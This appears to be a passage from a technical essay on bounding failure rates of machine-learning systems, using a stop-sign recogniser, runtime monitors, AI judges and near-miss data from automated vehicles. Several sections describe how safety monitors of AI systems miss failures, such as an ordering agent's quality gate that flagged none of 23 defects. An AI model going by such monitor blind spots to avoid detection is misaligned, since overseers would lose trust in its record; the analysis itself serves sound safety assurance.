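Kläs and colleagues give the combined result the same 99.99% confidence as each bound that goes into it, which is slightly too high. The bounds on the miss rate and the detection rate may each fail in one sample out of 10,000. The probability that at least one of them fails can be as high as two in 10,000, which leaves a joint confidence of 99.98%, whether or not the two bounds are independent. If q, e and the share of wrong labels also have bounds at 99.99%, the joint confidence is at least 99.95%.

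At such high confidence levels, the loss hardly matters. At the more usual 95%, five bounds together guarantee only 75% confidence. The combined claim may well be true even if one of the bounds fails, because the others usually leave some slack, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

To keep 99.99% confidence overall, each of five bounds needs 99.998% confidence. For a test without failures and a target of 0.002, this raises the number of signs needed from 4,601 to 5,405. Counting unflagged misses directly also helps, because it replaces two bounds with one.

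Expert estimates are a more serious problem. Kläs and colleagues concede that statistics alone usually cannot supply q, and they ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, an expert who meets this standard would be wrong about at most one such bound in 10,000, and nobody has a record long enough to demonstrate that. It would be more honest to state q as an assumption, show how the result changes if q is two or five times larger, and apply the confidence level only to quantities estimated from samples. The claim in the example is very sensitive to q. If q were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, uses outside the scope would use up the whole target unless some check caught them.

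Reich, a co-author of the framework, contributed to later work that represents expert opinion differently. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) ask experts how far they accept each claim in a safety case and how much information they have, then convert the answers into scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a driving function that handles construction zones, the belief score for the top claim is only 0.017, because the method multiplies the scores of all the claims beneath it. The scores show where the argument needs field data, but they are not failure rates, so the developer cannot insert them into the formula.

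### Why novelty detectors get no credit

The position check covers only half of the uses outside the scope. The other half includes redesigned signs, unfamiliar surroundings and things nobody has thought of. For these, a developer might install a novelty detector, which compares each input with the training data and flags any that look different.

A novelty detector does a different job from the other two monitors in the example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks of the operating conditions, detection of unfamiliar inputs and detection of the model's own errors. The paper notes that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A recogniser may correctly read a sign in an unfamiliar style and miss one that closely resembles its training images.

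Kläs and colleagues recommend novelty detectors as a last line of defence but give them no numerical credit. To measure e, the developer would need a sample of situations outside the scope, in the proportions in which they will occur, and such a sample cannot exist for situations that nobody has foreseen. The developer has plenty of images from within the scope, so they can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm. They can also compare two detectors on a chosen set of strange images. Neither result gives the share of future situations outside the scope that a detector will catch.

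Experiments support this caution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common detector, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, scored 0.537 at distinguishing dogs from the training classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so it represented them too similarly for the detector to separate them.

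In larger experiments, Li and colleagues used a particular set of unfamiliar images to select the internal features that best separated them from the familiar ones. This improved the detector's score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others. A detection rate measured on French stop signs may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on signs covered in stickers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already warned that results are too optimistic when developers choose both the familiar and the unfamiliar data.

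A developer can still claim credit for kinds of novelty that can be named and sampled. A developer who expects a particular new sign design can photograph prototypes and measure how many the detector flags. The credit is the share of out-of-scope uses that involve this design, multiplied by the lower bound on the detection rate. Unnamed kinds of novelty earn no credit. The position check follows the same pattern, but it also needs a rule for missing information. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that a monitor distinguish between conditions that hold, don't hold and are unknown. When a car loses its satellite signal near the border, the check should not count it as still in Germany.

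### The numbers that SafeML produces

Kläs and colleagues mention SafeML as an example of a method for detecting use outside the scope. It measures the statistical distance between the inputs in operation and the training data, and warns when it becomes too large. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with tables that give the probability of each variable's values depending on the others. The resulting probability seems at first to be the number that Kläs and colleagues say nobody can justify.

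The experiment simulated a platoon, a group of vehicles that follow a leader at short distances. A neural network classified German traffic signs, and SafeML compared the colours of each image with those of training images of the predicted sign. SafeML flagged the image if the difference in any colour channel was significant at the 1% level. The Bayesian network combined this flag with speed and distance to estimate the vehicle's state. In one case, the flag raised the probability of the state "critical ML failure" to 54.08%, and the vehicle switched to a simpler driving mode. Without SafeML, that state had a probability of 4.07% for vehicles within the speed limit.

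The 54.08% cannot serve as a detection rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list eight flagged cases, and the network gave exactly this figure in six of them, including one in which the classifier had read the sign correctly. They don't explain the source of the network's probability tables, which determine the figure. They report that SafeML sometimes overlooks errors, but not how often. They also treated misclassified images from an ordinary test set as potentially unfamiliar, which makes it harder to distinguish novelty from error.

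The 1% significance level limits false alarms, where SafeML flags an image that really does resemble the training data. Even this limit is not straightforward to set. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that SafeML lacked a systematic way to choose the distance threshold and the number of samples. Researchers have since proposed automatic methods, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists the threshold as a challenge.

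To calculate the probability that a flagged image is a failure, one needs the failure rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, all under the conditions of use. Suppose the recogniser misses 0.002 of signs, and the monitor flags 30% of the misses and 1% of the correct readings. Then

0.002 × 0.30 / (0.002 × 0.30 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.057

so only about 6% of the flags are real misses. Slowing down may still be the right response, because an unnecessary slowdown usually costs little and a missed stop sign can kill. A rough probability is good enough for that decision. For a failure-rate claim, the developer needs to know how many failures pass without a flag, and an invented detection rate would lower the bound without making the car any safer. Kläs and colleagues are therefore right to leave SafeML out of the formula, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues can still use it to decide when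 the vehicle should be careful.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that would not require a sample of unforeseen inputs. It groups recorded inputs into regions according to the network's internal representation, and accepts a new input only if it falls into a region where the network has performed well. The developer would then bound how often the network errs within these regions and how often the monitor can confidently classify a new input. Both bounds can come from recorded operation, provided that future operation resembles it. The monitor would still accept an unfamiliar object that falls into a familiar region, like the dog among the cats. They leave combining the two bounds into one guarantee to future work.

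### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Some developers start from a mathematical proof instead of a test. The proof shows that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and monitors check those assumptions during operation. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as its model predicts and that its sonar measures the distance to the pipeline within a known error. A strong current could violate the first assumption, and murky water could violate the second. The vehicle may still be safe if an assumption fails, so the probability that all of them hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

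This resembles the treatment of uses outside the scope in the stop-sign example, but the monitors give probabilities instead of flags. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), from the same group, shows how to combine them. If two monitors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that their assumptions hold, the simplest rule multiplies them to get 0.72. The developer must calibrate the monitors so that assumptions rated at 0.9 hold about nine times in ten, which requires data on when each assumption actually held. The error bounds also require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. Independence is doubtful for assumptions about the same component, since one blurred sonar image can violate several at once.

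The prediction of safety has three sources of error: the system may behave safely in ways that the model doesn't cover, it may remain safe although an assumption fails, and the combined monitor may be badly calibrated. If these errors are at most e₁, e₂ and e₃, the average error of the prediction is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first two make the prediction too pessimistic. Only bad calibration can make it overconfident, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

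Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle. For the car, multiplying the two probabilities reduced the average error in predicting safety to 0.13, from 0.24 for the better of the two monitors alone. For the underwater vehicle, the error was 0.11, about the same as that of the better monitor. In both cases, the stated confidence was too high by at most about 0.18. Such a monitor can be useful for deciding when to switch a vehicle to a backup controller. But an error of 0.18 is 90 times the stop-sign target of two failures in a thousand, so the monitor's output cannot support a claim about failures that rare.

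## Estimating a failure rate from exposure and detected failures

Once its cars are on the road, the developer can count the stop signs they pass and the misses that the monitor flags. Suppose the fleet has passed 500,000 signs with the monitor running, and the detection rate is 0.30, the lower bound from the test. Analysts have checked every flag and confirmed k of them as real misses. The developer can then estimate the total number of misses, including undetected ones.

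### The Poisson model with imperfect detection

Let λ be the miss rate per sign in operation, which may differ from the rate p in the test. Let T be the exposure and s the detection rate, which the previous section called d. A sign produces a confirmed detection if the recogniser misses it and the monitor flags the miss. This has probability λs, so the expected number of detections over T signs is λsT. If detections are rare and independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution:

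P(k detections) = e^(−λsT) · (λsT)ᵏ / k!

The Particle Data Group (2026), which publishes reference tables for particle physics, uses the same model for collision experiments. The expected count is the reaction's rate per unit of exposure, multiplied by the exposure and by the share of events that the detector selects.

The upper limit U(k) is the expected count at which k or fewer detections would have a probability of only 5%. With no detections, e^(−U) = 0.05 gives U = 3.00. With four, the limit is 9.15. Dividing by sT turns the limit into a bound on the miss rate, and a share 1 − s of the misses goes undetected:

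all misses per sign ≤ U(k) / (sT)

undetected misses per sign ≤ U(k) · (1 − s) / (sT)

| Confirmed detections | U(k) at 95% confidence | Bound on all misses per sign | Bound on undetected misses per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.000020 | 0.000014 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 0.000061 | 0.000043 |

At the 99.99% confidence that the stop-sign claim requires, the limits rise to 9.21 and 17.8, and the bounds on undetected misses rise to 0.000043 and 0.000083. Both bounds are far below the target of 0.002. At 95% confidence, about 3,500 signs without a detection would have been enough.

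The bound on all misses depends on exposure and detection rate only through their product, so doubling the detection rate lowers it as much as doubling the amount of driving. This matters most when exposure is limited. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough, a clean result from any test within a fixed budget of trials is uninformative, and that better detection is the only remedy.

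The low bounds should also make the developer suspicious. A recogniser with 150 misses among 100,000 test signs, 64 of them flagged, should produce about 320 detections in 500,000 signs, and chance doesn't explain getting only four. The recogniser may fail less often on the road because the signs there are much easier than the test images. But the count could also be this low without any drop in the failure rate, if the monitor flags a smaller share of misses in the car than it did in the test or if detections get lost before they reach the analysts.

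### What a silent monitor proves

The probability of no detections at all is

e^(−λsT)

A recogniser that misses 1% of signs would miss 5,000 in 500,000. With a detection rate of 0.30, the monitor would flag about 1,500 of those misses, so it is practically impossible that it would flag none. If the monitor detects only one miss in 10,000, the expected number of detections is 0.5 and the probability of no detections is 61%. With a detection rate of zero, that probability is 100%.

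A developer can therefore use a log with no detections to limit the miss rate only if they also have a lower bound on s, though that bound can be low. With 500,000 signs and no detections, a detection rate of 0.003 would be enough to meet the target at 95% confidence. With four detections, 0.009 would be enough. But the developer cannot tell from a log with no detections whether the monitor reaches even 0.003. They need other evidence, such as results from misses planted on purpose.

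*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a working product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Zero flags in 100 conversations give an upper bound of 3.7% on how often the gate flags a conversation, not on how often the agent fails.

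The gate reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks. A language model also graded each conversation, and it noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. The gate was not connected to these grades, so none of the notes raised an alarm. The gate caught none of 23 defects, so the lower bound on its detection rate is zero and U(0)/(sT) becomes infinite.

A monitor can also detect failures in some conditions and miss them in others. *CURA* (2026) tests a monitor for AI agents that operate a computer. The monitor detected 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none in another domain. An absence of alerts in that last domain would be no evidence of a low failure rate, even if the monitor's average detection rate were high.

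### Uncertainty in the detection rate

The detection rate of 0.30 is a lower bound that may be wrong. Allowing a 0.01% chance of error for this lower bound and 5% for the count gives at least 94.99% confidence in the bounds in the table.

The developer could also divide the 5% equally. At 97.5% confidence, the test's 85 flags among 200 misses give a lower bound on s of about 0.355, while U(k) rises to 3.69 for no detections and 10.24 for four. The bounds on all misses become 0.000021 and 0.000058, hardly different from before. The bound is much looser when there is little calibration data. If the test had produced only five misses and the monitor had flagged two of them, the lower bound on s would be 0.053, and the bound on all misses with no detections would be 0.00014.

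A Bayesian calculation averages over the plausible detection rates instead of assuming the lowest. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, work this out for particle detectors. They start from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and represent the detection rate by a gamma distribution, a curve that never goes below zero. If the detection rate has mean m and standard deviation σ, let a = (m/σ)² and b = m/σ². With no detections, the 95% bound is then

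λ ≤ (b / T) · (20^(1/(a − 1)) − 1)

For 85 flags among 200 misses, m is 0.425 and σ is about 0.035. The bound is 0.0000143, compared with 0.0000141 if the detection rate were known to be exactly 0.425. For four detections, the bounds are 0.000044 and 0.000043.

These bounds depend on the prior, but they are lower than those from splitting the error allowance, which assume both that the detection rate is at its lower limit and that the count is misleadingly low. In the cases that Heinrich and colleagues examined, 90% bounds based on the flat prior held at least 90% of the time. A prior that gave more weight to low rates reduced this to about 87% in the worst case, and an even steeper prior made the bound zero regardless of the data. Even with the flat prior, the bound is infinite if the calibration experiment detected nothing, which matches the result for the ordering agent's silent gate.

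*Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* describes the Cousins–Highland method, which averages the Poisson probability over a bell curve for the detection rate and then constructs a confidence interval. The bell curve gives some probability to negative detection rates, which are impossible. That probability is negligible for a detection rate of 0.425 ± 0.035, but not when the developer has barely measured the monitor's detection rate.

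### Correcting for false alarms

If there are too many flags to check, the developer knows only the share of signs that the monitor flagged, r. Some of these flags are false alarms. If the monitor flags a share f of the correctly read signs, then

r = λs + (1 − λ)f

and solving for the miss rate gives

λ = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form to estimate the failure rate of AI systems.

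At the rates used in the previous section (λ = 0.002, s = 0.30 and f = 0.01), the monitor raises 300 true alarms and 4,990 false ones over 500,000 signs, a flag rate of 0.01058. The formula correctly gives a failure rate of 0.002. But if the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.0105 instead of 0.01, the estimate falls to 0.0003, and at 0.011 it becomes negative.

The size of the problem follows from a variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Written for a failure rate, it is

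variance of λ = [r(1 − r)/T + λ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − λ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where m₁ is the number of known misses used to measure s, and m₀ the number of known correct readings used to measure f. The next table shows how much each measurement contributes to the standard error, the typical size of the error in λ.

| Measured quantity | Data | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
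| Flag rate | 500,000 signs | 0.0005 |
| Detection rate | 200 known misses | 0.0002 |
| False-alarm rate | 10,000 known correct readings | 0.0034 |

Together they give a standard error of 0.0035, which is larger than the target. Almost all of it comes from the false-alarm rate, f, because a small error in f affects nearly every sign, while an error in s affects only the few that the recogniser misses. Reducing f's contribution to 0.0002 would take about 2.9 million readings known to be correct.

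Checking flags takes much less work. If analysts review a random 1,000 of the 5,290 flags and find about 57 real misses, the standard error falls to roughly 0.0003. The developer could avoid the review by conservatively counting every flag as a miss, but the upper bound would then be 0.036, 18 times the target.

Subtracting expected false alarms can also make the limit too low when there are few flags. If the developer expects three false alarms and sees no flags, subtracting three from the limit of 3.00 leaves zero, as if the recogniser were perfect. The Particle Data Group describes a remedy, CLs, that divides the probability of so few flags by the probability that false alarms alone would produce so few. With an expected count of μ real detections, this is e^(−(μ + 3)) / e^(−3) = e^(−μ), and the limit returns to 3.00.

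A monitor whose flags are mostly correct when failures are common may raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates a robot monitor that flagged 87.9% of failed attempts and 7.25% of successful ones. The robot failed in 13.7% of attempts, so about two in three flags were correct. If it failed in only 0.2% of attempts, about one in 42 flags from the same monitor would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) finds a similar problem with AI tools that check for faulty citations. When 2% of citations are faulty, about 24 in 25 flags from the older model GPT-5.1 are false alarms.

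### The correction applied to AI judges

Researchers have recently applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of other systems. A developer can have a judge grade many outputs, have people grade a small sample, and use the sample to estimate the judge's errors. In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled cases are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. A width of 0.1 may be precise enough for comparing chatbots, but it is 50 times the stop-sign target.

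Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the highest acceptable failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in s and f. Their plots comparing methods use an acceptable failure rate of 25%.

For the stop-sign monitor, the target of 0.002 corresponds to a flag rate of 0.01058. With the calibration data in the table above, allowing for uncertainty at 95% confidence lowers the flag-rate limit to about 0.0089. The method protects against passing a bad recogniser, but at these rates it would usually fail even one that never missed a sign, because false alarms alone give a flag rate of 0.01.

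Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the difference s − f, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected estimate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². This check is useful but not sufficient for rare failures. A monitor that caught every miss and had a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a J of 0.99, but with 10,000 known correct readings, the error in f would still contribute 0.001 to the standard error, half the target.

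Fiedler's biology case study also shows the risk of reusing a calibration. One judge had a J of 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's, and applying a shared calibration to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A detection rate measured on one version of the recogniser may therefore be wrong for the next.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a detection rate of 0.871 and a false-alarm rate of 0.032 to look for similar pairs of items in scientists' reviews. It set the estimated rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the flag rate fell below 0.032. A zero estimate therefore means only that false alarms could explain all the flags. The false-alarm rate came from three errors among 94 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%. With a flag rate of 5%, the corrected estimate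 would be 2.2%, but false-alarm rates within that interval would give estimates anywhere from zero to 5%.

For the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate flags 10% of conversations, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%. They present this range as an illustration because they assumed the false-alarm rate and measured detection on recurring kinds of defect instead of individual conversations. When the flag rate is zero, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, even though the reviewer had found 23 defects.

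Pinterest uses AI labels every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half the positive labels are wrong. Pinterest normally reports the estimate without correcting for labelling errors, but corrects it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the labeller's bias could look like a real trend. Unlike a car maker, Pinterest can also send a random sample of all items to human reviewers, which reveals missed violations as well as false alarms.

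### Choosing the unit of exposure

The same record supports different claims depending on what the developer divides the number of failures by. Kläs and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, uses a failure rate for functions that run continuously and a failure probability for those that act on demand. A stop-sign recogniser has features of both, because it runs continuously but can miss a sign only when one is present.

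With four detections, the fleet may have missed up to 30.5 signs. If it encountered 500,000 signs at ten an hour and averaged 20 miles per hour, it drove for 50,000 hours and covered a million miles. The bound is then 0.000061 misses per sign, 0.00061 per hour or 0.00003 per mile. Another million miles on motorways without stop signs would halve the bound per mile but leave the bound per sign unchanged. A developer who reports only the rate per mile can therefore lower it by changing where the cars drive.

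Counting too much exposure makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low. If a car films each sign in thirty frames and the developer counts every frame as a demand, the bound is thirty times too low. Undercounting the signs is safer because it raises the bound.

Exposure must also include only operation while the monitor was running. If the fleet passed 500,000 signs but the monitor was active for only a fifth of them, T is 100,000 and the bound for four detections rises from 0.000061 to 0.00031. This bound applies to the whole fleet only if the monitored fifth is representative. If cars switch the monitor off in heavy rain, the record contains no evidence about misses in those conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, for AI systems that predict the results of their actions, a record without collisions supports a claim only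 about the version, scenarios and exposure it covers.

The unit also affects the number of false alarms. When the recogniser misses a sign, it reports that the image contains none, so the monitor has to pick out the error among all images with that answer. If one image in 500 shows a stop sign, 500,000 signs correspond to 250 million images. A false-alarm rate of 1% per image would produce about 2.5 million false alarms, compared with 300 real detections. The figure of 4,990 false alarms assumes that the developer can restrict the analysis to places with a stop sign, for example with a map.

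For online services, the choice is often between counting uses and counting users. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that are of violating content, as distinct from the share of users who see at least one such item in a day. If 0.1% of views are of violating content and everyone views 50 items a day, about 5% of users see at least one violating item when those views are spread evenly across users. The share is much smaller when a few users account for most of those views.

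## Inferring the rate of harm from near misses and other precursors

A fleet records far more hard braking, near misses and driver take-overs than confirmed failures, and most of these events harm nobody. A developer can use them in a claim about collisions only with a further premise, which states how often such a precursor leads to harm:

harm rate = precursor rate × probability of harm given a precursor

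The second term is the conversion factor. The equation covers only harm that follows a recorded precursor, so the developer has to add any collisions that happen without one.

### Why the conversion factor dominates the uncertainty

Suppose the precursor is a conflict, a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. If the fleet has 400 conflicts and no collisions at 500,000 stop signs, the conflict rate is 800 per million signs, with a 95% interval of about 720 to 880.

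If the conversion factor comes from the same record, its upper bound at 95% confidence is 3.00/400, or 0.0075. Multiplying this by the conflict rate, 400/500,000, gives at most six collisions per million signs. The 400 cancels out, so 3.00/500,000 gives the same bound without using the conflicts. Conflicts therefore add information only if the conversion factor comes from another source.

Suppose an earlier trial on similar streets recorded 1,000 conflicts, two of which ended in collisions. The factor is then 0.002, and the estimated harm rate is 1.6 collisions per million signs. But with only two collisions, the 95% interval for the factor runs from 0.00024 to 0.0072, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.8 per million signs. The relative variance of the estimate is roughly 1/400 from the conflict rate plus 1/2 from the factor. Because the factor contributes more than 99% of the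 variance, recording ten times as many conflicts in the fleet would barely narrow the range.

### Historical ratios

The simplest source for the factor is a ratio from past data. In the 100-Car study, American researchers recorded ordinary drivers in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. A presentation by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) lists 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. That is one crash for every 11 near-crashes, or one for every 120 incidents. For the fleet's 400 conflicts, the first ratio gives 36 collisions and the second about three. To choose between the ratios, the developer would have to know which category the fleet's conflicts resemble.

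The ratio also varies with the circumstances. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* models it as a function of context and event type, and reports reasonable agreement between predicted and observed crashes. But the model is based on 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, too few to separate the effects of many circumstances.

Much larger data sets don't solve the problem. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.3 million in California and 430,000 in Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. If crashes were proportional to hard braking, as a fixed conversion factor requires, the coefficient relating the logarithms of the two rates would be 1. It was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, roads with twice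 as much hard braking had 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

The true relationship may be steeper, because noise in the braking data biases such coefficients towards zero and the data cover only a recent period. Still, a developer who halved hard braking could not conclude from these results that crashes would halve too. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

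### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the risk of rare floods, replaces the fixed ratio with a curve. The analyst measures how close each conflict came to a collision, usually by the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and direction. The analyst then keeps only the conflicts whose shortest time to collision fell below a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and records the shortfall, which is how far below u it fell. A conflict that got down to 1.1 seconds has a shortfall of 0.4 seconds, and a collision has a shortfall of 1.5 seconds.

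If the threshold is extreme enough, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξ · y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Fitting the curve to the observed near misses gives the scale σ and the shape ξ. Setting y to u then gives the probability that a conflict below the threshold ends in a collision. Multiplying this conversion factor by the number of such conflicts per hour gives the collision rate.

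The analyst needs no collision data for this, but must assume that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes. Small errors in the shape parameter can also greatly change the estimate. With u = 1.5 and σ = 0.4, a shape of −0.20 implies that one conflict in 1,024 ends in a collision. A shape of −0.25 lowers this to one in 65,536, and below about −0.27 the formula gives a collision probability of zero.

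Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such predictions with real crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated one hour of morning traffic at each junction five times, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. At one junction, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulations of the same hour.

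Police reported 17 crashes at the five junctions over three years. When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the actual crash rates. When they pooled the hours before fitting, only three did. At a junction with one crash a year, the first method predicted 1.79 crashes a year and the second predicted 0.01.

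This is weak support for the method, because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. A guess of one crash a year would have had an average error of 0.53, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 for the two procedures. These guesses were chosen with hindsight, but they show that 17 crashes are too few to test the method well.

Liu and colleagues' published formula also leaves out the number of conflicts. It multiplies the probability for a single conflict by the number of observation periods in a year, which is correct only if each period has exactly one conflict below the threshold. This omission makes the predictions too low. Treating every hour of the year like the morning peak probably makes them too high, so the agreement with police records may be partly due to these errors offsetting each other.

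Counting the simulated crashes directly was far less accurate. The junction with the most real crashes had 2.67 a year, but the simulation implied 47,304. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the driver model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

Researchers have also begun to apply extreme value theory to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used the vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A follow-up to that work, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), adds near misses with roadside infrastructure. These are estimates of how dangerous the roads are, so a developer would need a separate analysis of the conflicts involving its own cars to make a claim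 about its software.

### Multiplying along an event tree

An event tree follows what happens after a precursor and assigns a failure probability to each barrier that could still prevent harm. Take a stop sign that the recogniser misses without a warning. Suppose that the car's map, its second source of information, lacks the sign in 5% of cases, that another vehicle is crossing in 10%, and that neither vehicle avoids the other in 20%. The conversion factor is

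0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

At the target of 0.002 undetected misses per sign, this gives two collisions per million signs. The developer can estimate each of the three probabilities separately without waiting for a collision, but the errors multiply. If each estimate could be too low by a factor of two, the result could be too low by a factor of eight.

Each probability must also apply to the cases that actually reach the barrier. Suppose the map lacks 5% of all signs but half of those the recogniser misses, because new signs cause trouble for both. The collision rate is then ten times what the 5% figure implies. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the success of a safety subsystem depends on which demands the machine-learning functions pass on to it. An update to the recogniser can change these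 demands, perhaps leaving only the hardest cases for the other barriers, so the developer can't simply apply the old conversion factor to the new version.

### Driver take-overs

The best-known precursor for automated vehicles is the disengagement, in which a test driver takes over from the system. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing in California. They allowed for Waymo's continual software changes by using eight software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the distance between failures as engineers find and fix faults. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results.

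After each take-over, every model predicted the distance to the next one using only the data up to that point. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the car covered less than the predicted median distance about half the time, less than the predicted 10th percentile one time in ten, and so on. Most models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, and compared the models by the probability each had given to the distances that actually occurred. Four of the corrected models roughly agreed on a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next take-over.

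Zhao and colleagues recommend the models for planning tests and advise against using them to show that a car is safe. If the latest update made the software much worse, the models' estimates would not reflect this until the next failure.

The conversion factor, which is the share of take-overs that would have killed someone without the driver, is also missing. At a constant rate, a median of 7,500 miles means about one take-over every 11,000 miles. To match the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, that share could be no more than about one in 8,500. Even if analysts could show that none of the 528 take-overs would have been fatal, the upper bound on the share would be 3.00/528, nearly 50 times too high.

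The count of take-overs depends on the driver's judgement. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to report a take-over if the technology failed or if safe operation "requires" one. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that an early Google record contained 341 take-overs. Of these, 272 involved technology failures and 69 were safety interventions by the driver, but Google singled out only 13 of the 69. Counting all 341 take-overs instead of those 13 raises the rate by a factor of about 26.

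If a company tells its drivers to be less cautious, the number of takeovers falls even though the software hasn't changed. Better software can have a similar effect, because drivers come to trust it and pay less attention. Zhao and colleagues warn that drivers may then fail to take over when they need to, so the number of takeovers can fall while the risk from each software failure grows.

Reporting rules also affect the trend in reported take-overs. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles in the state in a year, but they did not have to report take-overs that happened under deployment permits. A company's reported total could therefore fall because it moved cars from testing to commercial service.

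California has since dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the industry's argument that take-overs often happen for routine reasons. Test drivers' take-overs now count only when they respond to a system failure, so the new data cannot be used to continue the old series. Companies must also report when driverless cars become immobilised. They report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, and only if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. These figures therefore leave out a robotaxi that brakes hard for a child on a 25-mile-per-hour street.

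### When precursors and severe accidents have different causes

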